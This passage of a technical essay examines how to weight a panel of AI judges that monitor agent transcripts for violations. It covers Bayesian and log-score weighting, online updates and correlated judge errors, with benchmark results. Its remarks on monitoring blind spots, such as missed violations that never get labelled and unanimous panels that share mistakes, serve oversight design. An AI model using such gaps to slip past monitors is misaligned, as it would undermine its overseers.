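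Disagreement between studies is more informative about the exponent than agreement is. According to *ANPP* (2024), a paper on borrowing data from earlier clinical trials, any discrepancy between the studies eventually drives the exponent to zero. This can happen slowly. Pawel and colleagues find that even when a perfectly precise new estimate is three standard errors from the old one, the exponent's distribution has only a slight peak, near 0.1. Data on one quantity can therefore be enough to discard an expert, but not to fully endorse one.

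Carvalho and colleagues' applications fit this pattern. In a model of the bowhead whale population, the weight on one of two sources of prior information had a posterior mean of 0.40 and an interval from 0.02 to 0.91, hardly narrower than the uniform prior's. The data were more informative about a 1978 influenza outbreak at an English boarding school. Earlier studies suggested that each case would infect about 1.5 others, but a model without them estimated about 3. The weight on the vaguer alternative prior rose to 0.77, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.99.

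De Carvalho and colleagues reply that the weights are unimportant when the data are precise, because the data determine the answer. That is a fair defence if the aim is to estimate one quantity, but a team monitoring AI agents wants the weights for the next transcript, about which it has no data yet.

### How this differs from model averaging

Model averaging gives each expert a probability proportional to its marginal likelihood, so dividing the four marginal likelihoods by their sum produces the last row of the earlier table.

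The two methods become identical as the Dirichlet parameters approach zero. In that limit, each draw from the prior puts all the weight on one expert, with every expert equally likely, and the posterior average of the weights equals the model-averaging probabilities. Before any data, the pool is the equal-weight linear pool. Dirichlet(1/10) is close to this limit, so its average weights resemble the model-averaging probabilities but are somewhat more equal.

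The logistic-normal averages agree even better with model averaging. Carvalho and colleagues attribute this to the distribution's greater flexibility, but much of the agreement may come from how they set its parameters. They matched it to Dirichlet(1/10), which makes the log of the ratio between any two weights normal, with a standard deviation of about 14. The logistic-normal prior therefore discards more in each draw than the Dirichlet does, with about three quarters of its draws giving one expert more than 90% of the weight, compared with 53% for the Dirichlet.

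Using model-averaging probabilities as weights in a logarithmic pool would be a mistake, because they are probabilities of being right and the pool uses its weights as exponents. In another simulation by de Carvalho and colleagues, five experts had means of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and five of ten trials succeeded. The expert with a mean of 0.5 received a model-averaging probability of 0.710. With the five probabilities as weights, the logarithmic pool had a mean of only 0.31, because the experts at 0.1 and 0.2 had much more concentrated distributions. A linear pool with the same weights has a mean of 0.53. De Carvalho and colleagues conclude that there is "no hope to reliably learn the weights" from those data.

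Model averaging also has a different aim. It is meant to find the one right model, so with enough data it usually ends up with a single model, even when a combination would predict better. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) cites the objection that its weights reflect how well each model fits the data and don't evaluate the model's predictions. In the simulations by Yao and colleagues, two simple models learned from 200 data points and then predicted 50 new ones. The four scenarios included cases where one model was right, both were, and neither was. In all four, choosing logarithmic-pool weights by predictive score was among the best of six methods, which included model averaging.

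### Many labelled verdicts

The problem is different with AI judges, which can assess thousands of transcripts. Every judge gives a separate opinion on each labelled transcript, so each one is a new test of the judges. There is also no hidden proportion between the weights and the data, because the human's verdict directly settles whether there was a violation.

Suppose there are n judges and T labelled transcripts. Let qₜ(w) be the pooled probability of a violation on transcript t if the human found a violation, and one minus that probability if the human found none. With a Dirichlet prior whose parameters are x₁ to xₙ, the posterior is

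posterior(w) ∝ w₁^(x₁−1) · … · wₙ^(xₙ−1) × q₁(w) · q₂(w) · … · q_T(w)

Each qₜ(w) already includes the normalising constant. The pooled log-odds are a weighted sum of the judges' log-odds, so the model is a logistic regression (the standard model for yes/no outcomes) with no intercept and with non-negative coefficients that sum to one. Standard software can easily sample weights from the posterior. For a new transcript, the panel's probability is the pooled probability averaged over these samples.

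With the prior Dirichlet(1,1,1), the same three judges start with average weights of one third each. If a human confirms the violation, the weights move to 0.35 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.32 for C. If the human finds no violation, they move to 0.25, 0.34 and 0.41. The second verdict moves the weights more because the pooled probability favored a violation. Judge A loses weight in that case because it gave a violation the highest probability.

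How quickly the weights become clear depends on the transcripts. With two judges, each labelled transcript adds information of about p(1−p)d², where p is the pooled probability and d is the difference between the judges' log-odds. The standard deviation of a weight is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. The table shows how many labels would bring it down to 0.05, for an interval of about 0.1 on either side:

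| Kind of transcript | Pooled probability | Difference in log-odds | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judges disagree as much as A and C do | 0.83 | 2.5 | about 440 |
| The judges nearly agree | 0.83 | 0.5 | about 11,000 |
| Clearly harmless | 0.01 | 1.0 | about 40,000 |

So a large archive of harmless transcripts would provide little information about the weights. A team with a limited budget should label the cases where the judges disagree and the pooled probability is far from 0 and 1. Choosing cases this way doesn't bias the posterior if the model is right, because the model takes the judges' probabilities as given and predicts only the label. If two judges nearly always agree, their separate weights may stay uncertain, but then the way the weight is split between them hardly changes the pooled probability.

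These figures assume that each label is an independent test. If the same agent makes the same mistake in a thousand transcripts, the formula counts a thousand tests, but they mostly show how the judges handle that one mistake. The model also assumes that one set of weights suits every kind of transcript, which is doubtful when judges vary so much between tasks.

The prior matters less as labels accumulate, but if its parameters are below one, as in Dirichlet(1/10), the posterior density is still infinite wherever a weight is zero. A program that searches for the most probable weights would therefore set some weights to zero and discard those judges, regardless of the labels. Averaging over the posterior avoids this problem. Yao and colleagues, who search for the single best set of weights, use parameters of 1.01, which keep every weight above zero, though possibly only slightly.

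Some recent work on AI judges puts the prior on each judge's errors instead of on the pool's weights. Li treats each judge as a voter with an unknown accuracy a. If the judges' errors are independent, the best weight on a judge's vote is ln(a/(1−a)), which is 1.39 for an accuracy of 0.80 and zero for an accuracy of 0.50. This rule discards a judge for doing no better than a coin toss, and a judge's weight doesn't depend on who else is on the panel. But a vote ignores how confident the judge was. *BayesJudge* (2026) keeps a full posterior distribution for each judge's position bias and tests the model on unseen items by averaging over draws from it.

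Such models are most useful when labels are scarce. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares a simple Bayesian correction of a judge's scores with a more flexible neural network. With 100 labelled items, the Bayesian method reproduced the distribution of scores better and was equally accurate on individual items. The network became the better choice somewhere between 100 and 1,500 labels. A panel of three judges has only two free weights, so fitting them should take fewer labels than training a network, provided the judges disagree on the labelled transcripts.

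With enough labels, the posterior narrows around the weights whose pool gives the human verdicts the highest average log score. Some of those weights may be zero, for example if a judge only repeats another judge with added noise. The hierarchical method can therefore end up discarding judges as firmly as maximum entropy does, but which ones it discards depends on the labels rather than the shape of the judges' distributions.

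## Weights learned from past verdicts

A team that has labelled some transcripts can choose the weights whose pooled probabilities best predict those labels. This uses evidence about whether the judges were right, which the maximum-entropy and minimum-KL rules don't use. A judge's learned weight can still be zero because the judge adds no information to the others, or only because its probabilities are too high or too low overall.

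### Fitting weights by log score

On one labelled transcript, the pool's log score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the human's verdict:

log score = w₁ ln p₁ + w₂ ln p₂ + … + wₙ ln pₙ − ln Z

As before, pᵢ is judge i's probability for the correct verdict and Z is the total of the weighted products. Since ln Z is convex and the other terms are linear in the weights, the score is concave, meaning it never curves upward as the weights change. The sum of the scores over many transcripts is also concave. A program can therefore find the best weights by improving them until no small change helps. This method isn't guaranteed to work for maximum entropy.

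Neyman and Roughgarden prove that the loss is convex in the weights whenever the pool matches the scoring rule, as the logarithmic pool matches the log score. Mismatched pairs can lose this property. If a team fits a logarithmic pool to the Brier score on yes/no questions, the loss on a transcript is the square of the probability given to the wrong verdict. That loss stops being convex in the pooled log-odds once the probability passes two thirds, so a search for the best weights can get stuck.

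Suppose judge A gives each of 100 transcripts a 0.95 probability of containing a violation, judge C gives each 0.60, and a human finds violations in 75 of them. The best weights are 0.27 for A and 0.73 for C, which give a pooled probability of 0.75. If the human finds 95 or more violations, A gets all the weight, and if the human finds 60 or fewer, C does. Each judge gives all the transcripts the same probability, so the weights only correct the judges' calibration.

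Requiring the weights to sum to one can make a zero weight misleading. Suppose one judge's log-odds are always exactly twice another's, so that the two contain the same information. If one of them is well calibrated, it gets all the weight and the other gets zero. Letting the weights have any non-negative sum avoids this, because a weight of one half can shrink the larger log-odds to the right size, but the pool is then no longer guaranteed to be externally Bayesian.

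### When a weaker judge gets weight

Heskes, in *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools* (1997), splits the pool's error into two parts. If q is the true distribution, then

KL(q||pool) = average KL(q||judge) − disagreement

where the average uses the pool's weights. This is a rearrangement of the earlier identity for the distribution closest to the judges, and the disagreement is −ln Z. If the transcript given to A, B and C did contain a violation, their average loss under the log score is 0.262, and subtracting their disagreement of 0.074 gives the pool's loss of 0.188.

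A judge with a large error of its own can therefore still deserve weight if it disagrees with the others enough. Differentiating Heskes's formula shows how much is enough. Start with all the weight on the better of two judges, judge 1. Moving a little weight to judge 2 improves the pool if

loss of judge 2 − loss of judge 1 < KL(judge 1||judge 2)

with all three terms averaged over the labelled transcripts. The right-hand side is the extra loss judge 2 would have if judge 1's probabilities were correct. So judge 2 gets weight only if it does better on the real labels than judge 1's probabilities imply. If judge 1's probabilities already take into account everything that judge 2's could add, the two sides are equal and judge 2 gets nothing. This can happen to a judge that is almost as accurate as the best one.

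To make the fitting easier, Heskes approximates the disagreement using the KL divergences between pairs of judges. For A, B and C, the approximation gives 0.073, and the exact value is 0.074. Finding the best weights is then a quadratic program, a standard problem that software solves quickly.

Heskes found that the solution usually sets many weights to zero. A team can save computation by not running those models, but the zeros may depend too strongly on imprecise estimates of each model's error. Heskes suggests generating about 20 plausible sets of error estimates, finding the best weights for each, and averaging them. A model's final weight is then zero only if all 20 solutions leave it out. Heskes was combining neural networks of one type, trained on resampled versions of the same data, so one would expect a good deal of redundancy. In earlier regression experiments that Heskes cites,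 weights chosen in a similar way performed better than both equal weights and keeping a single network.

### Updating the weights after every verdict

Labels usually arrive gradually, so a team may prefer to adjust the weights after each one. Neyman and Roughgarden analyse a method called online gradient descent, which moves the weights in the direction that would have improved the latest score and then makes sure that they are still non-negative and sum to one. For a yes/no question, the push on each judge's weight is

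(verdict − pooled probability) × judge's log-odds

where the verdict is 1 for a violation and 0 for none. Suppose A, B and C start with equal weights and each step is a tenth of the push. If the human finds no violation, the weights become 0.22, 0.35 and 0.43. If the human confirms the violation, they become 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, a much smaller change, as in the Bayesian update.

Regret is how far the pool's total score falls short of the total that the best fixed weights, chosen with hindsight, would have achieved. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that for a bounded scoring rule, regret over T verdicts grows no faster than √T, so the average shortfall per verdict goes to zero. The proof doesn't require the transcripts to resemble each other or arrive in random order, which is useful when a company keeps changing its agent.

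The guarantee doesn't cover the log score, the score that matches the logarithmic pool, because the log score is not bounded. When there is no violation, a judge's loss grows without limit as its probability approaches 1. If A had given 0.9999 instead of 0.95 and there was no violation, the same step size would have taken A's weight from one third to zero after a single mistake, though A could regain weight later. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* obtains a similar guarantee for the log score by assuming that the experts are calibrated, which is a lot to assume of AI judges.

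Another solution is to keep every judge's probability between 0.001 and 0.999, so that no loss exceeds 6.9. With three judges, the usual bound on gradient descent's total shortfall over T transcripts is then about 17√T. After 10,000 labelled transcripts, the bound still allows an average shortfall of 0.17, nearly as large as the pool's loss of 0.188 in the earlier example. Gradient descent normally does far better than its worst case, but a team with a few hundred labels shouldn't rely on the bound.

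The guarantee also covers only transcripts that somebody labels. If reviewers read only the transcripts that trigger an alert, the weights never reflect violations the panel missed.

### Weights from accuracy alone

When judges return only a verdict, Li's rule weights each vote by the log-odds of the judge's accuracy. This is the same as adding up the judges' log-odds with a weight of one each, using each judge's track record in place of its stated confidence. Li also keeps the weights closer to zero when there are few labels. A judge that got 3 of 4 cases right has a weight of 0.69, while one that got 75 of 100 right has 1.07.

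A judge that is right 30% of the time gets a weight of −0.85, so its votes count in reverse, and it is as informative as a judge that is right 70% of the time. A logarithmic pool with non-negative weights can't reverse a judge, so ignoring such a judge is usually the best it can do. In practice, Li recommends removing judges that are reliably below chance, which is more conservative than the theory.

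The rule assumes that judges' errors are independent, that both verdicts are equally likely beforehand, and that each judge is equally accurate on both. The last two assumptions cause serious problems when violations are rare. If 1% of transcripts contain a violation, a judge that always answers "no violation" is 99% accurate and gets a weight of 4.6. It would outvote two judges with 90% accuracy, whose weights add up to 4.4, even though its answer contains no information. To avoid this, a team needs to estimate each judge's accuracy separately for violations and harmless transcripts, which requires a reasonable number of labelled violations.

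Li's experiments compare using every judge with keeping only the most accurate ones, on four benchmarks where judges pick the better of two answers. At first, discarding judges helped. On JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs with objectively correct answers, the best three judges had an average log loss of 0.501 and were right 80.3% of the time, while all 38 judges together had a loss of 1.224 and were right 73.9% of the time. Most of the full panel's verdicts were correct, but its probabilities scored worse than answering 0.5 every time, which gives a loss of 0.693. The panel was far too confident because its 38 votes were added up as if they were independent.

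Li then fits a curve that converts the panel's probability into a better-calibrated one. With this correction, the full panel's loss on JudgeBench falls to 0.016, compared with 0.019 for the best five judges. The full panel also beats the best three and the best five on the other three benchmarks. Li concludes that a team with labels should calibrate all its judges rather than discard the weak ones.

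The corrected losses look too low, though. Any probability on the wrong side of 0.5 has a loss of at least 0.693, so an average loss of 0.016 means that at most 2.3% of the verdicts were wrong, compared with 26% for the same panel before the correction. A curve that uses only the panel's combined probability can't correct that many errors unless moving the cut-off happens to fix nearly all of them. This could happen, for example, if almost all the correct answers had the same code in the data, in which case the curve would mostly learn the code. Until someone rules this out, the experiments are better evidence for correcting these weights for overconfidence than for keeping weak judges.

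### Reliability without labels

Judges' answers can reveal some kinds of unreliability even when nobody knows the truth. Suppose a judge prefers the first of three texts to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. At least one of those answers must be wrong. Qian and colleagues use this kind of inconsistency to estimate how much to trust each judge.

Their method, BT-σ, is based on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every text i a quality sᵢ and sets the log-odds that text i beats text j to sᵢ − sⱼ. BT-σ adds a number σₖ for each judge k:

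judge k's log-odds that i beats j ≈ (sᵢ − sⱼ) / σₖ

A program finds the qualities and σ values that best fit all the judges' answers together. If a judge's answers don't fit any consistent ranking, its σ is large and its answers have less effect on the estimated qualities. A weak judge's influence therefore shrinks gradually as its σ grows, but never reaches zero.

Qian and colleagues tried this with eight small open models on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings. They measured agreement with the human ratings by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. BT-σ averaged 0.505, compared with 0.494 for the same model without the σ values and 0.452 for simple averaging. A version that used the human ratings to calibrate each judge averaged 0.502, slightly below BT-σ.

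The inverses of the σ values also correlated with the judges' consistency (0.90) and with their agreement with the human ratings (0.72). But the best judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504 on its own when Qian and colleagues fitted the basic model to its answers. The panel's advantage was that finding the best judge required no labels.

A judge can be consistent without being accurate, for example by always preferring the longer text. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by most of the judges may survive in the final ranking. Doubling all of a consistent judge's log-odds also halves its σ and gives it more influence, even if the extra confidence is unjustified.

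To use BT-σ in oversight, a team would have to ask its judges which of two transcripts shows the worse violation. A judge that gives one probability per transcript can't contradict itself in this way, so there would be no inconsistency to measure. The result would be a ranking of transcripts, so the team would still need labels to decide where in the ranking to start sending alerts. The method also uses token probabilities, which rules out many commercial models.

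### Different weights for every item

JudgeMoE, which Liu and colleagues published in October 2026, computes new weights for each item. Its six judges are open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and score items from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. A small neural network called a gate takes their score distributions as input and produces weights that sum to one. The system then reports the pool's mean score.

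Liu and colleagues trained the gate to bring this mean close to human scores, so the training doesn't maximise the log score. They also divide every exponent by 0.7, which makes the exponents sum to 1.43 and sharpens the pool.

The tests used both scales on each of five datasets, which cover summaries, dialogue, reasoning, helpfulness and translation. The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores over these ten conditions. The covariance-aware weights are the same for every item and give less influence to judges whose errors are large or correlated with other judges' errors.

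| Method | Mean rank correlation | Advantage of per-item weights (95% interval) | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.304 | 0.079 (0.039 to 0.119) | 0.010 |
| Covariance-aware weights | 0.341 | 0.043 (−0.001 to 0.085) | 0.105 |
| Best single judge | 0.341 | 0.042 (−0.007 to 0.088) | 0.105 |
| Per-item weights | 0.383 | | |

Only the advantage over equal weights is statistically significant. The best single judge is hard to beat in this comparison because Liu and colleagues picked it separately for each condition after seeing the results, whereas a real team would have to choose in advance.

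Even the 0.383 is open to doubt, because the averages may include items on which Liu and colleagues trained the gate. For most of the datasets, the number of items in the results equals the size of the whole dataset. Eight of the ten conditions also have results on separate test items, where a fixed set of weights averaged 0.337 and per-item weights averaged at most 0.315.

Liu and colleagues later added six conditions without changing the design. On average across the published results for those six, per-item weights beat the best single judge by 0.035 but were 0.004 worse than covariance-aware weights. One well-chosen set of weights for all items may therefore provide most of the benefit.

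The gate sometimes discards nearly the whole panel. In one published example, a single judge had a weight of 0.98, so the effective number of judges was 1.04, and the pooled score was much closer to the human score than with fixed weights. In an example from the dialogue data, the pooled score was 0.90 but the human score was 0.33, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Five judges gave between 0.34 and 0.51, and the sixth gave 1.00 with a weight of only 0.31. Liu and colleagues selected these examples because they were extreme, but the second does show one nearly certain judge dominating the pool.

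Suppose a logarithmic pool gives six judges equal weights, and five of them each consider one score three times as likely as another. The sixth judge can reverse the panel's preference if it favours the other score by more than 3⁵, or 243, to one. In an equally weighted linear pool of yes/no probabilities, one judge cannot overrule five who each give 0.75, however confident it is.

### When adding or removing a judge changed the result

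JudgeMoE failed most clearly on translations scored from 1 to 5. Weighting its six judges equally gave a rank correlation of 0.002 with human scores, and per-item weights gave 0.038, while the best judge alone reached 0.141. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, had a correlation of −0.148, and the gate had already reduced its average weight to 0.006. Liu and colleagues then used separate labelled data to select two judges, dropped the other four, and retrained the gate. The correlation rose to 0.165.

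Liu and colleagues say the weak judge contaminated the pool and the coarse scale left too little information to recover from. But Qwen2.5-7B's weight looks too small to have done the damage. Because Liu and colleagues add a millionth to each probability before taking logarithms, a judge with a weight of 0.006 could lower a score's relative probability by only about 11%, even if it gave that score zero probability.

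The other weights look like a bigger problem, because on average nearly half the total went to two judges whose correlations with human scores were 0.02 and −0.03. The retrained gate had only two judges to choose from, which left far less opportunity for that error. A negligible weight in a team's log doesn't show that the weak judge caused a bad result, or that the remaining weights are sensible.

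Adding a strong judge can also make a panel worse. COMET, a model built specifically to score translations, had a correlation of 0.433 by itself on the 1-to-10 scale. Three of the AI judges, pooled with per-item weights, reached 0.247, and adding COMET lowered this to 0.162. But with equal weights, adding COMET raised the correlation from 0.203 to 0.393. So the learned weights caused the drop, and the logarithmic pool itself worked reasonably well.

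The reverse happened with summaries. When Liu and colleagues added BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, per-item weights reached 0.670 but equal weights only 0.193. In either case, a team without labelled data could not have known which weights to trust. With labels, it would have chosen to use COMET alone for translation.

A larger model may be a better use of computation than a panel of small ones. Liu and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V3.2 alone on four conditions, where it averaged 0.571, compared with 0.497 for the six-judge panel. They estimate that the panel needed about 1.4 times as much computation.

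### Pairs of models on ForecastBench

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of learned weights, using ForecastBench, which collects models' probabilities for yes/no questions about future events. Forecasting differs from reading transcripts, but a probability for a yes/no question is closer to an alert decision than a quality score is.

They arranged 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that all its members had answered. In each group, they found the model with the best Brier score on the test questions and combined every pair of weaker models, 1,121 pairs in all. They fitted the weights on half of the questions and tested them on the other half.

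| Pool | Pairs that match or beat the group's best model | Pairs that match or beat both of their members |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Linear, learned weights | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Logarithmic, equal weights | 4.6% | 61.5% |
| Logarithmic, learned weights | 7.5% | 91.2% |

Learning the weights improved the Brier score for 85% of pairs with the linear pool and 77% with the logarithmic pool. Combining more than two models added little. With learned linear weights, at least one pair matched the best model in 11 of the 16 groups, compared with 12 groups for combinations of three models and 11 each for combinations of four and five.

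The linear pool's lead over the logarithmic pool is less decisive than it looks, because the comparison was uneven. Peng and colleagues required the weights to be non-negative but not to sum to one, so a linear pool could scale all the probabilities down. In one group of mostly older models, the best pair had weights of 0.45 and 0.23, which turned two forecasts of 0.50 into 0.34 and two forecasts of 0.95 into 0.65. In a logarithmic pool, two forecasts of 0.50 always produce 0.50, because their log-odds are zero and remain zero under any weights. The linear pool could therefore correct a general tendency to overestimate the chance of "yes", while the logarithmic pool could only make forecasts more or less extreme.

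The published weights support this explanation. In nine of the 16 groups, the weights of the best linear pair added up to between 0.66 and 0.81, so the program scaled the forecasts down considerably. In the other seven, they added up to roughly one. The linear pool matched the best model and the logarithmic pool didn't in four groups, three of which were among the nine. In the group with weights of 0.45 and 0.23, the linear pool did better for all 28 pairs.

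Peng and colleagues checked whether recalibration alone could explain the success of their pairs. They corrected each weaker model separately, multiplying its log-odds by a fitted number and adding a fitted constant, or intercept, which can shift every forecast towards "no". The best corrected model matched the group's best original model in seven groups, but it matched the best pair in only two. Combining models therefore did more than recalibrate them. However, they never gave the logarithmic pool an intercept, so the study doesn't show whether averaging probabilities is better or the logarithmic pool only lacked this adjustment.

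The choice of score also favoured the linear pool, because Peng and colleagues fitted and tested both pools with the Brier score, the linear pool's natural match. They divided the questions at random, so the training and test questions came from the same period. A team that learns weights from last month's transcripts and uses them on a new agent faces a harder problem.

### Adding an intercept to the logarithmic pool

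In JudgeMoE, the logarithmic pool did better than the linear pool with the same judges and the same kind of gate, averaging a rank correlation of 0.407 compared with 0.383. This doesn't contradict the ForecastBench result, which used the Brier score. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the items, so it doesn't change if every score is too high by the same amount, whereas the Brier score penalises that error. Order matters when a monitoring team decides which transcripts to read first, but an alert threshold of 0.75 also requires the probabilities to be at the right level.

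If the judges' probabilities are too high or too low overall, fitting a logarithmic pool can discard good judges. Suppose A, B and C give each transcript in a large set a 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 probability of containing a violation, but only 30% of the transcripts contain one. A pool with weights that sum to one can't go below its lowest judge, so the best fit gives C all the weight and still returns 0.60. Maximum entropy also gives C all the weight, and in both cases the only reason is that C's probability is the lowest.

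An intercept fixes this by shifting the level separately:

pooled log-odds = b + w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

The intercept b can correct a shared tendency to overestimate violations, so the weights can reflect how well each judge distinguishes violations from harmless transcripts. The log score remains concave, so fitting is no harder. If the weights are fixed and sum to one, the pool remains externally Bayesian, because evidence that adds the same amount to every judge's log-odds adds that amount to the pooled log-odds.

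If the team also lets the weights sum to any non-negative number, it can correct overconfidence but gives up external Bayesianity. The model is then an ordinary logistic regression on the judges' log-odds with non-negative weights. For three judges, the team has to fit four numbers (three weights and an intercept) instead of two.

The intercept depends on how the team picks the transcripts to label. If the team uses an archive of known incidents, violations will be far more common in the labelled set than in normal use, and the fitted intercept will be too high. Picking transcripts by the judges' probabilities does not cause this problem if the model is right.

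With only a few dozen labels, a team could keep the judges' weights equal and fit only the intercept, which corrects the overall level of the probabilities.

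## Judges that make the same mistakes

Equal weights are a poor choice if some judges are near-copies of each other. Suppose a team adds a fourth judge to A, B and C (0.95, 0.80 and 0.60) without realising that it is the same model as A under another product name. The new judge also gives 0.95, so the equal-weight logarithmic pool rises from 0.829 to 0.872. A's opinion now has half the total weight, even though the new judge added no information about the transcript.

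Rules that use only the judges' probabilities can't correct for shared mistakes, because two judges that both give 0.80 look the same whether or not they misread the same line. If a panel includes a copy of a judge, minimum-KL weights count the copy as another term in the average. Maximum-entropy weights ignore it, because a copy doesn't change which pooled probabilities the panel can produce, but they would also ignore a fourth judge that reached 0.95 on separate evidence. Li's weights have a similar gap because they depend on each judge's accuracy, and two judges with 80% accuracy may fail on the same transcripts or on different ones. Comparing the judges' errors on labelled cases would show directly whether they make the same mistakes.

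### Two judges with correlated errors

Economic forecasters have had a formula since 1969 for the weights that minimise the variance of a combined forecast's error. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, credits it to Bates and Granger. The formula can be applied to a logarithmic pool if we treat each judge's log-odds as the right log-odds plus an error that averages zero. The pooled error is then the weighted average of the judges' errors.

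Let s₁ be the standard deviation of the better judge's errors, s₂ that of the worse judge's, and r the correlation between them. With weights that sum to one, the variance of the pooled error is

w₁²s₁² + w₂²s₂² + 2w₁w₂rs₁s₂

which is smallest when

w₂ = (s₁² − rs₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂)

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two errors, so it is positive unless the errors are identical. The numerator is positive only if the error correlation, r, is below s₁/s₂, the ratio of the smaller spread to the larger. The worse judge therefore gets zero weight when r equals this ratio and negative weight when r is higher.

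The table uses spreads of 1 and 2, so the better judge alone has an error variance of 1. The fourth column uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which are inversely proportional to the judges' error variances and do not depend on the correlation.

| Error correlation | Best weight on the worse judge | Variance, best weights | Variance, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | Variance, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
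| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.75 |
| 0.80 | −0.33 | 0.80 | 1.31 | 2.05 |

At a correlation of 0.80, the numerator is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and the denominator is 5 − 3.2 = 1.8, so the worse judge gets a weight of −0.33 and the better one 1.33. The negative weight makes sense because the worse judge tends to make larger versions of the better judge's mistakes. If the better judge gives log-odds of 2 and the worse one gives 3, both are probably too high, and the formula returns 1.67.

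In theory, this correlated judge is as useful as one with unrelated errors, since the variance is 0.80 in both cases. But the correlated judge needs a negative weight to achieve this, which is awkward in oversight. If the team rules out negative weights, the best weight for this judge is zero, and the variance is 1.00.

### When dropping a judge is justified

This zero weight is better justified than the zeros that maximum entropy produces. It is based on how the judges' errors relate on labelled cases, and any positive weight on the worse judge would make the pool less accurate than the better judge alone. The team can save money by no longer running the worse judge. But the zero depends on which other judges are on the panel, so the dropped judge becomes useful again if a company withdraws the better model.

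Forecasters also drop forecasts deliberately before choosing weights. *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations* (2022) argues that which forecasts to drop should depend on the diversity of the whole set as well as the accuracy and robustness of each forecast.

The formula's weak point is that a team has to estimate the correlation between the judges' errors. Suppose two judges have error spreads of 1 and 1.1 and a true correlation of 0.90, so that the best weight on the second is 0.04. With 50 labelled cases, the estimated correlation could easily be off by 0.05. An estimate of 0.85 would give the second judge a weight of 0.19, while an estimate of 0.95 would give it −0.38, so whether the team drops that judge depends largely on chance.

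For two near-copies this does little harm, because they give almost the same answer. Even a weight of −0.38 raises the error variance by only 4%. Larger panels are more vulnerable because there are more correlations to estimate, with 36 pairs among nine judges. If the errors are normally distributed, estimating the weights from 50 cases adds about 2% to the error variance for two judges and about 20% for nine. *Forecast combinations* cites studies from 1974 and 1983 in which weights calculated without the correlations did better than weights calculated with them.

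Forbidding negative weights offers some protection. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, explain that this constraint gives the same weights as reducing some of the estimated variances and covariances and then allowing negative weights. For spreads of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.80, it is equivalent to reducing the larger spread to 1.67 and the correlation to 0.60. The constraint therefore has a similar effect to assuming that a high estimated correlation is too high. *Forecast combinations* also describes a two-step method that sets some weights to zero and then moves the rest towards equality, which seems sensible for a team with few labels.

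Liu and colleagues tested covariance-aware weights on AI judges and found that they did better than equal weights in seven of ten conditions. The gain was largest on the dialogue data scored from 1 to 5, where the judges' errors were highly correlated. The rank correlation with human scores rose there from 0.31 to 0.49. Two of the three losses came from a dataset with only 151 items, too few for a reliable estimate.

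### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli measured error correlations among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two datasets, the models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. On a third, they chose the better of two hypotheses. Each dataset had 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

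For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, with 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average on the main dataset, MNLI, was 0.391. If k judges have equally variable errors and an average correlation of r, averaging their errors leaves as much variance as averaging the errors of

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. This is the effective number of independent votes, and for Kohli's panel it is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. It can't exceed 1/r, or 2.56, however many similar judges join the panel.

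Kohli also simulated how accurate a majority vote would be if the judges kept their individual error rates but erred independently. The last row of the table gives the results of an additional test in which the judges chose between two chatbot answers.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Majority vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
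| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

A team without labels can't tell which judge is best, so the panel still protects it from relying on the worst one. But the panel's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them. If their errors were independent, they would have been right on more than 99.9%. This matters in oversight because people are least likely to check a unanimous "no violation".

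Removing one judge raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI in six of the nine possible cases. The largest gain, 1.3 percentage points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely resembled those of Claude and GPT-4o. That gain is probably partly luck, because it is the largest of nine differences.

Some of the correlation comes from ambiguous items. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree on, and 36 of the 51 that every judge got wrong were in the third of items with the most disagreement. On those, the judges may have sided with a large minority of people. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of the correlation, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

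The study tests votes, not pooled probabilities. A logarithmic pool could do better than a vote if judges tend to be unsure when they share a mistake, and worse if they tend to be confident.

Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the judges rather than in how one combines them, because established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for judges with independent errors. But neither method behind that figure uses the correlations between the judges' errors. One weights judges by accuracy, and the other, Dawid–Skene, estimates their error rates without labels by assuming independent errors. When Kohli based the weights on the error correlations, they closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench and did slightly better than majority voting on MNLI and SNLI, but on AlphaNLI they scored 86.2%, below the majority vote's 88.7%.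 So 11% is not a general limit, though using the correlations carries the risk that forecasters found decades ago.
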